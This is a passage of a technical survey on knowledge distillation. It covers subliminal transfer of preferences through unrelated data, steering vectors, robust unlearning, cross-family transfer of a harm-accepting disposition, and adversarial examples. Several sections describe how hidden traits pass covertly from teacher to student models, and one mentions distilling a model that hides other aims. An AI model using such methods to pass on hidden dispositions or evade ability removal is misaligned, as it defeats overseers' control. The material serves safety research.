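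Li and colleagues then changed the teacher's prompts. Students answered "cat" 90.8% of the time after training on number lists, 63.1% after training on replies to strings of random words, and 34.3% after training on answers to medical questions. They conclude that less structured prompts reach a broader range of the model's features, as noise does in the digit network.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure. The medical training set used only 30 questions, so each appeared over 300 times among the 10,000 examples. Replies to random words can use a much wider vocabulary than lists of numbers, but they transferred the preference less well, which is the opposite of what a simple measure of breadth would predict.

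In another experiment, the student was trained to match some of the 3,584 coordinates of the teacher's last-layer activations directly. With 500 coordinates chosen at random, its output was "cat" about 88% of the time. This fell to 50 to 63% with two to five coordinates, and to about 6% with one. As with the auxiliary outputs, a few numbers per input can be enough when there are many inputs.

### A steering vector in the student

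These language-model students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product forms the update:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA.$$

The rank $r$ is often as small as 8, and $\alpha$ sets the scale.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that such a student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that pushes a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activations. They measured how the cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifts the student's. The two shifts grew closer in direction as training went on, while the shift in a student trained on ordinary numbers showed little similarity to the teacher's.

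Interventions supported the account. When Blank and colleagues removed the teacher's vector while it generated numbers, the data lost almost all of their effect. When they added the vector to a teacher without a cat prompt, its data transferred the preference. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the trained preference, so the vector explains much but not all of the effect.

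The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, students picked up most of the preferences that Blank and colleagues could induce by adding a vector to the original model (a rank correlation of about 0.75). Neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs.

In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, Blank and colleagues found reliable transfer with LoRA and Adam. They found none with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, or with LoRA and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when SGD fitted the numbers equally well.

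They traced the failure of SGD to a small share of the LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominate its updates. When they froze the 10% of parameters to which Adam had given the smallest step sizes and trained the rest with one step size, the preference transferred. So the transfer doesn't require Adam's separate scaling of every parameter, as long as something limits the updates to the few dominant ones.

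Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agree that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning, but in their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, SGD and Muon transferred preferences about as well as AdamW. Blank and colleagues tried these settings and could not reproduce the result with SGD, so the disagreement about the optimiser remains open.

Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at an intermediate rank, and that the best rank depends on the animal. With the cat teacher, students named cats in 39.0% of answers at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.4% at rank 128. With the eagle teacher, students named eagles in 22.8% of answers at rank 8 and a peak of 71.9% at rank 128.

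The context of the question mattered just as much. The rank-8 student named cats 39.0% of the time with Qwen's default system prompt, which was also present in training, and 2.6% of the time without a system prompt. Most of the effect came from the trained updates at one word of that prompt, the model's own name. This fits the gradient picture, since the gradient for a question that shares tokens with the training data should overlap more with the training gradients.

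### Noise in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, asked whether the preference is transferred through meaningful associations in the numbers, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or through accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the transfer depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

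This result is compatible with the theorem, which applies to any shared starting weights, including ones with added noise. Extra noise may create more accidental overlaps between the gradients of unrelated inputs, and with a shared start every such overlap helps transfer. But the noise may also have changed other things that affect transfer, such as how confidently the model predicts each number. Hadley and Gultepe tested only one form of noise, two models and eight animals, and they don't claim to have shown that accidental connections are the main cause in ordinary models.

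Their other results conflict with the steering-vector account. When they biased a teacher by adding a vector to its activations, the student learned an update at the same layer that closely resembled that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the student showed no such resemblance, although its preference changed at least as much.

The results may conflict partly because the two studies used different vectors. Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift the system prompt caused while the model wrote numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used a vector derived from requests such as "Tell me about cats", which may differ from that shift.

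That can't explain a second test, in which Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. Numbers from a steered teacher transferred the preference even more strongly than with LoRA, but numbers from a prompted teacher did not transfer it reliably. They placed the vector at one layer and used different models from those in Blank and colleagues' main experiments. How well a single vector summarizes a prompt may therefore depend on the model.

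Even the basic effect varies between laboratories. In Llama 3.1 8B, students of Hadley and Gultepe's prompted teachers chose the target animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in the same model. The outcome depends heavily on rank, prompt and training settings, so a failure in one set-up is weak evidence that a model can't learn this way.

### How much the theorem explains

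In the digit networks, the first-order theorem explains most of what researchers have observed. Transfer requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and it passes through the hidden layers. The projection recovers nearly all of the teacher's relevant movement, and each step tends slightly in the right direction. Blank and colleagues confirmed that the digit experiment works with plain SGD on all the weights, as the theorem suggests. It failed when they trained only the biases, so their steering-vector account doesn't extend to this network.

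The theorem fits the language-model experiments less well, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student and differs only in its input text. In the theorem's terms, $\Delta$ is zero. The theorem fits a teacher with a steering vector better, because adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is the same as changing that layer's bias. If the model has such a bias, the steered teacher's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. This may be why Blank and colleagues found that students learn even random steering vectors. For a prompted teacher, the argument holds only to the extent that a steering vector approximates the prompt's effect.

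The part of the theorem about the student doesn't match either. Adam rescales each parameter's update, so its first step can move the student away from the teacher. Suppose the linear student trains on $(3, 1)$ and its teacher has moved by $\Delta = (1, -2)$. The gradient descent step along $(3, 1)$ has a dot product of 1 with $\Delta$, but Adam's step along $(1, 1)$ has a dot product of $-1$.

LoRA also weakens the guarantee. It normally starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ random, so the first gradient step changes only $B$. If $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, this step changes $W$ by a negative multiple of $G A^\top A$ instead of $G$. Averaged over random choices of $A$, the matrix $A^\top A$ is a multiple of the identity, so the product with $\Delta$ is non-negative on average. For a particular low-rank $A$, the product can be negative.

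The students also learn from text sampled from the teacher, not from its full probabilities. Sampling adds noise to the gradient but doesn't change its average. Filtering can shift the average because it changes which answers the student copies.

Full fine-tuning with SGD comes closest to the theorem's conditions, but both Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues found that preferences do not transfer under full fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a first step but not its size. When the teacher was steered, Blank and colleagues still found steering vectors in fully fine-tuned students, though more weakly than with LoRA. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student could also learn the patterns in the teacher's numbers directly, without the preference behind them. This may be easier for a student with more trainable weights.

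The linear theory doesn't explain why transfer peaks at an intermediate rank or why the best rank differs between cats and eagles. So for language models, the theorem makes it unsurprising that unrelated data can push a student towards its teacher, but we can't use it to predict whether the push will be large enough to change the student's answers.

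## Distillation experiments: what students copy outside their training data

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a large network on MNIST, then trained a smaller student network to copy its output probabilities on images that included no 3s. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test images of 3s correctly. Most of its errors on 3s occurred because its bias for that class was much too low. When they raised the bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right.

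The two networks had different sizes, so they can't have started from the same weights, which subliminal learning usually requires. The student learned about 3s because 3s have a lot in common with other digits.

### Learning a digit from the other nine

A teacher that has learned all ten digits gives class 3 a slightly higher probability when the image is an 8 that looks a little like a 3 than when it is a 1. The student has to reproduce these small differences. Hinton and colleagues made them easier to learn by raising the temperature, which means dividing the scores by a larger constant before the softmax to make the probabilities more even.

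The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for 3 is proportional to $p_3 - q_3$, where $p_3$ is the student's probability and $q_3$ the teacher's. If the student were trained only on the teacher's decisions, $q_3$ would be zero on nearly every image. Training would then push the score for 3 down almost everywhere, as it does for a token that never occurs in a language model's training text. When the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, the gradient can have either sign, so the student learns which strokes are evidence for a 3.

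A calculator display shows why this can be enough. Suppose each input has seven coordinates, one for each segment of the display, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. Then

$$x_3 = x_9 + x_1 + x_8 - x_4 - x_0.$$

The 3 therefore lies in the span of the other digits. A linear student that matches a linear teacher's score for class 3 on the other nine digits must also match it on the 3. This holds even if the scores include a bias, because the combination adds the bias three times and subtracts it twice. A 3 is off-distribution in the usual sense, but it lies entirely within the data span, like the input $(50, 0)$ for the two-weight student.

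Handwritten digits vary much more than calculator digits, so even a few classes can cover many directions. When Hinton and colleagues trained a student on 7s and 8s alone, it misclassified 47.3% of all test digits. After they lowered its biases for those two classes, the error fell to 13.2%. The biases were probably wrong because changing them is the quickest way to fit a restricted training set. If the teacher's probability for 3 is low on every training image, lowering the student's bias for 3 corrects its output on all of them at once.

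### Teachers that fail on purpose

In the digit experiment, the teacher treats the missing class consistently with the others. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses teachers whose behaviour changes abruptly outside their main domain. Each teacher learns to classify CIFAR-10 images normally, while an extra loss term trains it to make its outputs and internal features on a second set of images as different as possible from those on CIFAR-10.

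Hong and colleagues trained one 34-layer teacher to fail on STL, a dataset of photographs of the same kinds of objects as those in CIFAR-10. They trained another to put all images of digits into one designated class. They then distilled each teacher into an 18-layer student.

| Network | Accuracy on STL | Digits put in the designated class |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 10.4% | 100.0% |
| Student trained on CIFAR-10 only | 58.1% | 30.0% |
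| Student trained on the outside images only | 10.4% | 100.0% |
| Student trained on both | 10.5% | 100.0% |

The student trained only on CIFAR-10 did far better on STL than its teacher. It learned to recognise the objects and did so in the STL photographs too, but it did not learn the teacher's failure there. Once its training included STL images, it copied that failure almost perfectly.

The 30% for digits is harder to interpret. An even spread over ten classes would give 10%, so the student may have copied some of the teacher's behaviour. But an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier might also put many digits into one class because they look more like that class than the others. The experiment has no student trained on an ordinary teacher's outputs for comparison.

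The contrast with the missing 3 fits the linear picture. The strokes of a 3 also appear in other digits, where they affect the teacher's probabilities. The deliberate failure depends on whatever distinguishes the outside images from CIFAR-10, and the teacher learned to separate the two sets of images. The teacher's outputs on CIFAR-10 therefore probably contain little information about the failure.

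A student can pick up such a failure even without seeing real outside images. In data-free distillation, a generator network creates the training images and is trained to find ones on which the student and teacher disagree. Most recent methods also require these images to match the average activations stored in the teacher's batch-normalisation layers. In a non-transferable teacher, those averages come from both object and digit images, so the generator produces mixtures of the two.

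With two such methods, the students classified 76.1% and 97.9% of real digits as the designated class. When Hong and colleagues dropped the matching requirement, the figures fell to 14.7% and 8.0%, though the students from both versions classified CIFAR-10 poorly. What a student inherits therefore depends on which directions its training inputs cover, not on whether anyone intended to include the outside data.

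### Distillation after unlearning

Two networks with the same outputs can also respond differently to further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Unlearning is meant to remove an unwanted ability from a trained model, but existing methods mostly suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

The main language experiment used a reference model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The goal was to remove its ability in Korean. A second model, the oracle, learned only from the English text. Two students were then trained to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights.

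Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on Korean for 500 steps, the student with inherited weights recovered the language quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never been trained on Korean. The same happened in a second experiment on removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

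The inherited weights must speed up relearning by changing the gradients. A network that once learned Korean still has features suited to it, so each step of fine-tuning reduces the error more. A frozen component that stores the old ability could not have this effect in a linear model, where each change in the outputs depends only on the current errors and the inner products between inputs. Two linear students with the same outputs on the Korean text would therefore relearn it at exactly the same speed, whatever their frozen components.

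Because no oracle is available in practice, Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to the reference model and distilled the resulting models into students with random starting weights. The students relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

The quality of the teacher affected how robust the student was. In the arithmetic experiment, the best method produced a teacher that solved 80% of the wanted problems and 1.3% of the unwanted ones. The method that gave the least robust student produced a teacher that solved 62% of the wanted problems and 6.8% of the unwanted ones.

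Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting points between inherited and random weights:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a fresh set of random weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the student keeps 40% of each inherited weight and receives a little noise. They then distilled the unlearned model into this damaged copy of itself. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the removal more robust but required more training to repair the damage. The amount of noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights without any noise also worked.

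At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The advantage was smaller on a more realistic test, removing hazardous knowledge from a two-billion-parameter model. The method again made the removal more robust, but general knowledge scores fell by almost five points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little after the damage, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

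*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later post by a member of the team, argues more broadly that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible, because a network's abilities share the same weights and no method can remove just one of them. On this view, removing an ability requires damaging the network, but the damage doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone.

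The post also recommends distilling a model that behaves well while hiding other aims, because a fresh student "learns what the teacher is pretending to be". This reasoning partly assumes that hidden traits pass to a student only if it shares the teacher's starting weights. The author calls the account speculative, and later evidence shows that the assumption is false for some kinds of traits.

### A disposition that crosses between model families

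Tang and Yen (2026) found in *Imprinting* that language models can take on a teacher model's disposition from its answers to ordinary science questions, even if teacher and student come from different companies. They used 22 short scenarios to train two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harm to people when this served its task and the other to avoid such harm.

Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions, which had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained separate students on each version's correct answers. The students then took a test in which they managed a business operation and had to choose between reaching a goal and protecting people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model protected people. Tang and Yen repeated the experiment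 with teachers made from Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters.

| Teachers | Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 44.3% | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 10.4% | 16.4% | 6.0 |
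| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 30.3% | 30.7% | 0.3 |

(The gaps are calculated before rounding.) The Qwen teachers differed by 31 points, so the first student reproduced most of the difference. With two further random seeds, the gap was 18.7 and 23.2 points for the Qwen student and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite, so the effect recurred, but its size varied. The effect was also fairly specific, since the students showed no consistent pattern in their willingness to answer harmful requests, which the teachers' training had not significantly changed.

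Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker, and for Granite it was almost absent. The Mistral teachers differed from each other by 27 points, almost as much as the Qwen teachers, so a weak contrast between teachers can't fully explain the weaker transfer. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

To locate the signal, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the positions in an answer where the other teacher would have chosen a different next token. About 2% of positions qualified. When they excluded these positions from the students' training, the gap fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of other positions, chosen at random, left the gap at 27.1 points for Qwen and 26.1 for Granite. A few tokens therefore carry a disproportionate share of the signal, but a statistically significant part remains without them.

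Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before training. In every combination, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often, though the gap ranged from under 4 points to more than 26.

Later safety training, which trained students to prefer safer answers, also failed to close the gap. It made the students of both the harm-accepting teacher and an unmodified Qwen3-32B more harm-avoiding, but for the Qwen student a difference of 13 points remained, about as large as before.

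### Why a shared start was unnecessary

These students started from different weights than their teachers, but all the models had already trained on large amounts of text, much of it probably the same. This may have given them similar features, and models with similar features can have gradients that overlap in similar ways.

In the earlier example with 20 unrelated inputs, a student with shared starting weights picked up 0.8 of the teacher's change, because its gradient overlaps always had the same sign as the teacher's. If pretraining makes the signs agree for 15 of the 20 inputs, the student picks up $(15 - 5) \times 0.04 = 0.4$, half as much as with a shared start. Shared pretraining data and overlapping gradients are therefore compatible explanations, because the data could make the gradients overlap.

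The results fit this account only loosely. The largest gap occurred between two Qwen models, which also share a vocabulary. But Ministral took on more of the disposition from the Qwen teachers than from the Mistral ones, even though Ministral and Mistral-Small come from the same company. Granite responded strongly to one family of teachers and hardly at all to the other. If similarity between models matters, a common developer is a poor measure of it.

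Alternatively, the answers may reveal something about the disposition to any sufficiently capable reader. A cautious writer may explain a chemistry problem differently from a reckless one, and a student that has read a great deal of text may associate the style with the attitude. The effect survives paraphrasing, which supports this explanation. That support is limited, however, because about two thirds of the words at divergence positions still distinguished the teachers after Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers.

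The most frequent divergence tokens are ordinary words and symbols, none of them about harm or safety. But "hold" was characteristic of the harm-avoiding teacher and "spread" of the harm-accepting one, and each word appears in that teacher's training scenarios. One of the harm-avoiding endings, for example, is to "hold the change until the injury risk is removed". The teachers' science answers may therefore contain traces of the wording they were trained on. This would make the transfer less mysterious than a signal hidden in lists of numbers, and would also explain why a shared start was unnecessary.

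Tang and Yen also ran a version in which each student trained on its own answers instead of the teachers' text, and a teacher supplied only the probability it gave to each piece of text. The gap was 7 points for the Qwen student and 9 for Granite. The disposition can therefore pass through the teacher's probabilities alone, so the content of its explanations can't be the only route. But if a teacher gives "hold" an unusually high probability, the student can learn the same association from its own text.

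We would need a student with different pretraining to choose between the explanations. If a student pretrained on entirely different text still took on the disposition, similar features would be a less likely cause. Using a student with random starting weights would be a stricter test, but that student would first have to learn enough language from the teacher's answers to be tested.

The results on unlearning and on dispositions are compatible, because the students had different things to learn. To acquire Korean, a student needs an enormous amount of information, and a teacher that no longer shows any Korean doesn't supply it. A pretrained student can already argue for caution or for taking a risk, so a small bias across many of the teacher's answers is enough to shift the balance between the two. Distillation into a fresh student is therefore better evidence that a suppressed ability is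 gone than that a teacher's attitudes are gone.

### How often students agree with their teachers

Most reports on distillation give the student's accuracy, which doesn't show whether it copied the teacher or just learned the task. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) compared the students' predictions with their teachers', using more than 4,000 trained models for images, sound and text. As a control, they trained networks with the student's design on the correct labels only. In a second control, the student copied a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. This teacher conveyed even less than a random network would, because a random network's outputs depend on the input.

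The table shows how often a smaller student's top prediction differed from its teacher's on ordinary test data, when the teacher's outputs made up 90% of the training signal.

| Student and teacher | Control trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ImageNet | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Pico-GPT and Nano-GPT, Shakespeare text | 25.2% | 21.4% |

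On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, distillation made almost no difference. The teacher had fitted its training images so well that its outputs on them were nearly identical to the correct labels, so the student had little else to copy. The student could learn the missing 3 only because the teacher's probabilities contained more information than its predicted classes.

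When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a TinyImageNet teacher on randomly altered images, it fitted its training data less closely and its students copied it more. The student in these runs had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. Distillation reduced the disagreement between them from 19.6% to 13.6%, so the student was still far from a perfect copy. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that raising the temperature, which had been part of Hinton and colleagues' method, reduced the copying.

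When students copied their teachers, they mostly copied the mistakes. In the TinyImageNet runs with altered images, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on inputs the teacher got wrong, far more than on inputs it got right. In a small language model, agreement rose by up to 10 points on inputs the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 on inputs it got right.

Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern, but some of the imbalance is expected. When the teacher is right, a network trained on the labels usually agrees with it already, so agreement has less room to rise. The student can also learn the teacher's particular errors only from the teacher, whereas it can learn the correct answers from the labels too.

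### Whether students inherit robustness

Test data from the training source can't show whether a student also follows its teacher on other data. In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026), the performance gap between teacher and student was substantially larger on off-distribution data than on in-distribution data. The students were smaller than their teachers, so limited capacity may explain part of this, but Kannangara and Dutta mainly blame misleading cues that happen to predict the answer in the distillation data.

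*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects similar findings for other properties. Students that score well on the main task can still lose their teacher's resistance to adversarial inputs, reliable confidence estimates, or performance on rare groups. In one study of models for computer code, student and teacher behaved differently in up to 62% of cases that a comparison of accuracy had missed. In general, the training objective constrains the student only on the inputs and outputs it includes.

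Kannangara and Dutta's remedy is to include more inputs. A language model paraphrases each training example in several ways, changing its style, sentence structure and length but not its correct answer. The teacher labels every version. If its predictions vary a lot between versions of the same example, the method gives that example a smaller weight:

$$w_i = e^{-D_i/\tau},$$

where $D_i$ is the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions and $\tau$ controls how strongly disagreement counts. Students trained this way had the best accuracy on 15 of 16 off-distribution tests. Compared with standard distillation, the average gain was 4.3 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 14.9 for answering questions about a text.

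Like the round blue object in the shape-and-colour example, the paraphrases separate cues that always occurred together, so the student can learn which of them the teacher uses. The weights address a different problem, since the teacher itself may rely on the wrong cue. The comparison with standard distillation includes both changes, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

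## Small input changes orthogonal to the training data

If no training image varies in the direction of a faint pattern, adding that pattern to a photograph moves it partly outside the data span, even though the photograph still looks familiar. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly to affect a person's judgement but enough to change a network's decision. Melamed and colleagues calculated how strongly a trained network responds to small changes outside the data span when its first-layer weights keep their initial values in those directions.

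### How steep the output is where there are no data

Their network has $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x).$$

The sign of $N(x)$ gives the predicted class. The entries of each $w_i$ start as independent normal random numbers with variance $1/d$. Each output weight $u_i$ is randomly set to $1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ and stays fixed, so gradient descent on the logistic loss trains only the first layer. All training inputs lie in a subspace of dimension $d - \ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the data. The number of examples and their arrangement within the subspace don't matter.

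Theorem 4.1 is about the gradient of the output with respect to the input, not the parameters. It shows how steeply the output changes as the input moves. Let $P$ be the projection onto the data subspace, and let $x_0$ be an input in that subspace that activates $k$ of the $m$ units. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights, the trained network satisfies

$$\big\|(I-P)\nabla_x N(x_0)\big\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

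The proof uses the fact that the network is linear near $x_0$, where its gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active units. The orthogonal part of this sum contains only the frozen parts $(I-P)w_i$. These do not affect training or which units $x_0$ activates, so they are still independent random vectors after training. Each term $u_i(I-P)w_i$ has $\ell$ random entries with variance $1/(md)$, so the sum of $k$ such terms has an average squared length of $k\ell/(md)$, and the theorem guarantees at least half of this average.

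For $d = 784$, $\ell = 700$ and half the units active, the guaranteed slope is 0.47 and the typical slope is 0.67. If the output at $x_0$ were 1 and the slope stayed constant at 0.67, a change of length 1.5 would bring the output to zero. An input whose 784 coordinates are all around 1 has length about 28, so this change is about 5% of the input's length.

In the unused directions, the trained network is exactly as steep as an untrained one. Earlier work showed that changes of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which is about 1 in this example, can flip the output of random fully connected networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove the same for random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, and show that a single gradient step finds such a change with probability at least 95%. This result doesn't extend the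 frozen-weight argument to trained convolutional networks, because training on real images usually changes their filters in every direction.

### One direction that flips every label

A steep slope at $x_0$ doesn't guarantee that the label will flip, because moving the input can switch units on or off. Theorem 5.1 deals with this by constructing a particular direction:

$$v = \sum_{u_i < 0} (I-P)w_i \;-\; \sum_{u_i > 0} (I-P)w_i.$$

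If $\ell$ is much larger than $m$, adding $\alpha v$ with $\alpha > 0$ to an input with a positive output lowers that output. The signal entering a unit with a negative output weight changes by $\alpha\|(I-P)w_i\|^2$, plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the overlaps between this unit's frozen weights and those of all the others. The squared length is about $\ell/d$, while the overlaps add up to only about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$, with either sign, so the squared length is larger. The signal therefore rises in every unit that pushes the output down and falls in every unit that pushes it up. For an input with a negative output, subtracting $\alpha v$ raises the output.

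The direction $v$ is the same for every input in the data subspace, and only the sign and length of the change depend on the input. If the change instead followed the gradient at $x_0$, the more obvious choice, the proof could not rule out that inactive units switch on and undo the effect, because that gradient includes only the active units.

The theorem requires

$$\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d),$$

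and it bounds the length of the change by

$$8\sqrt2\,|N(x_0)| \cdot \frac{m}{k'} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label.

These constants are poor. With $d = 784$ and $\ell = 700$, the condition allows at most three hidden units, and a network with 100 units would need more than 64,000 unused directions. For three units, one of them active and opposing, the bound on the length of the input change is 36 times the output. If the output is 1, this bound is greater than the length of the input.

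The theorem is more informative about scaling. If the shares of unused directions and of active opposing units stay fixed, the bound doesn't grow with $d$, while the length of a typical input grows like $\sqrt d$. The network's output also grows slowly, because the logistic loss has almost no gradient once the network is confident. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the output on the training points it classifies least confidently is at most of order $\log^2 d$.

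They call the condition on $\ell$ a limitation of their proof technique, and a rough calculation supports this. If we treat the network as linear near $x_0$, with half its units active, its slope along $v$ is about $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ell/d}$, regardless of the number of units. In the example, a change of length 2 would then flip the sign of an output of 1.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

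Since the orthogonal slope comes entirely from frozen weights, dividing the initial weights by ten also divides the slope by ten. Theorem 6.1 states this for initial weights with standard deviation $\beta$: with the same probability as before, the orthogonal slope is at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}.$$

The usual choice is $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$. When $d = 784$, lowering it to $1/(d\sqrt2)$, about a fortieth of the usual value, keeps the slope below $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036. Flipping the sign of an output of 1 would then take an input change of length about 28, the same length as the input.

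Weight decay has the same effect gradually. The upper bound in Theorem 6.2 is the bound for standard initial weights multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, the factor by which weight decay shrinks weights that training otherwise leaves unchanged for $T$ steps. With $\eta = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, shrinking them by a factor of forty takes about 37,000 steps. Both theorems limit the slope only at $x_0$, so they don't rule out a smaller change that flips the label.

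Melamed and colleagues tested how the size of the first layer's initial weights affects a three-layer network's vulnerability to attack. They divided these weights by various factors, trained the networks, and attacked 200 random points with projected gradient descent, which searches step by step for a small change that flips the label. One set of attacks could change the input only within the data subspace, another only orthogonally to it, and a third in any direction. The data were either random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, or MNIST digits reduced to their 32 main directions of variation.

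On both datasets, orthogonal and unrestricted attacks needed larger input changes when the initial weights were smaller, but attacks within the data subspace succeeded about as easily as before. The theory predicts this, since training sets the weights within the subspace.

It also limits how much the remedy can achieve. Suppose the output is 1 and the slope is 0.67 orthogonal to the data and 0.5 within the subspace. An unrestricted attack combines both slopes and needs a change of length 1.2. Dividing the initial weights by ten raises this length to nearly 2. Even initial weights of zero could not raise it above 2, because a change of that length within the subspace is enough for an attack.

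The theorems don't cover deep networks, but the same remedies worked when Melamed and colleagues repeated their experiment with seven points on a line in a five-layer network. With smaller initial weights in every layer, or with weight decay, the decision boundary ran almost perpendicular to the line. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports a similar effect in graph networks, which classify connected items such as papers that cite each other. The larger the initial weights, the more vulnerable these networks were.

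### Does the effect survive long training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute how much frozen weights matter. They point out that the orthogonal weights no longer contribute to a network's decisions once it has trained to convergence with the logistic loss. They attribute the vulnerability that Melamed and colleagues found to stopping training early and to large initial weights.

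This is correct in the limit, but as with the linear student on hard labels, the other weights outgrow the frozen ones only slowly. When only the first layer trains, the output on the training data grows roughly like $\log t$ while the orthogonal slope stays the same, so the change needed to flip a label also grows like $\log t$. Training for a million steps instead of 1,000 only doubles it. If the output weights train too, they amplify the effect of the frozen weights, and the change needed to flip a label grows even more slowly.

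In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) prove a similar delay in about the smallest possible case. Two ReLU units with biases learn to separate the numbers $-1$ and $1$, and the most robust boundary is at 0. Eventually each unit responds to only one of the two inputs. In the unit that responds to 1, the difference between weight and bias then stays fixed, as does the difference between a pixel's weight and the bias when that pixel is white in every training image. A similar combination stays fixed in the other unit.

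The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant set by what remains of the initial weights, while its denominator grows like $\log t$. Halving the boundary's distance to 0 therefore requires squaring the number of steps. The two training inputs, each extended by a 1 for the bias, span the whole plane, so the initial weights persist here because each unit gets no gradient from one of them.

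Haldar and colleagues accept that initial weights can matter in a finite training run but propose a different main cause. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small random shift away from the subspace that contains the real signal. The shifts are useless to a person, but each one always occurs with the same label, so the network learns to use them. As the number of extra dimensions grows, an attack along these shifts can succeed with smaller changes to each pixel.

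In their simulations, smaller initial weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust. This doesn't contradict the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, because the shifts occur in the training data and so lie in its span, where those remedies aren't expected to help.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain with learned shifts. They added a grey border to every MNIST image, and networks trained on the larger images were easier to fool, even though a border that is the same in every image can't help predict the label. Weights left over from initialization are a natural explanation, but the networks were convolutional, so filters trained on the digits also respond to changes in the border.

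### Data that almost fill a subspace

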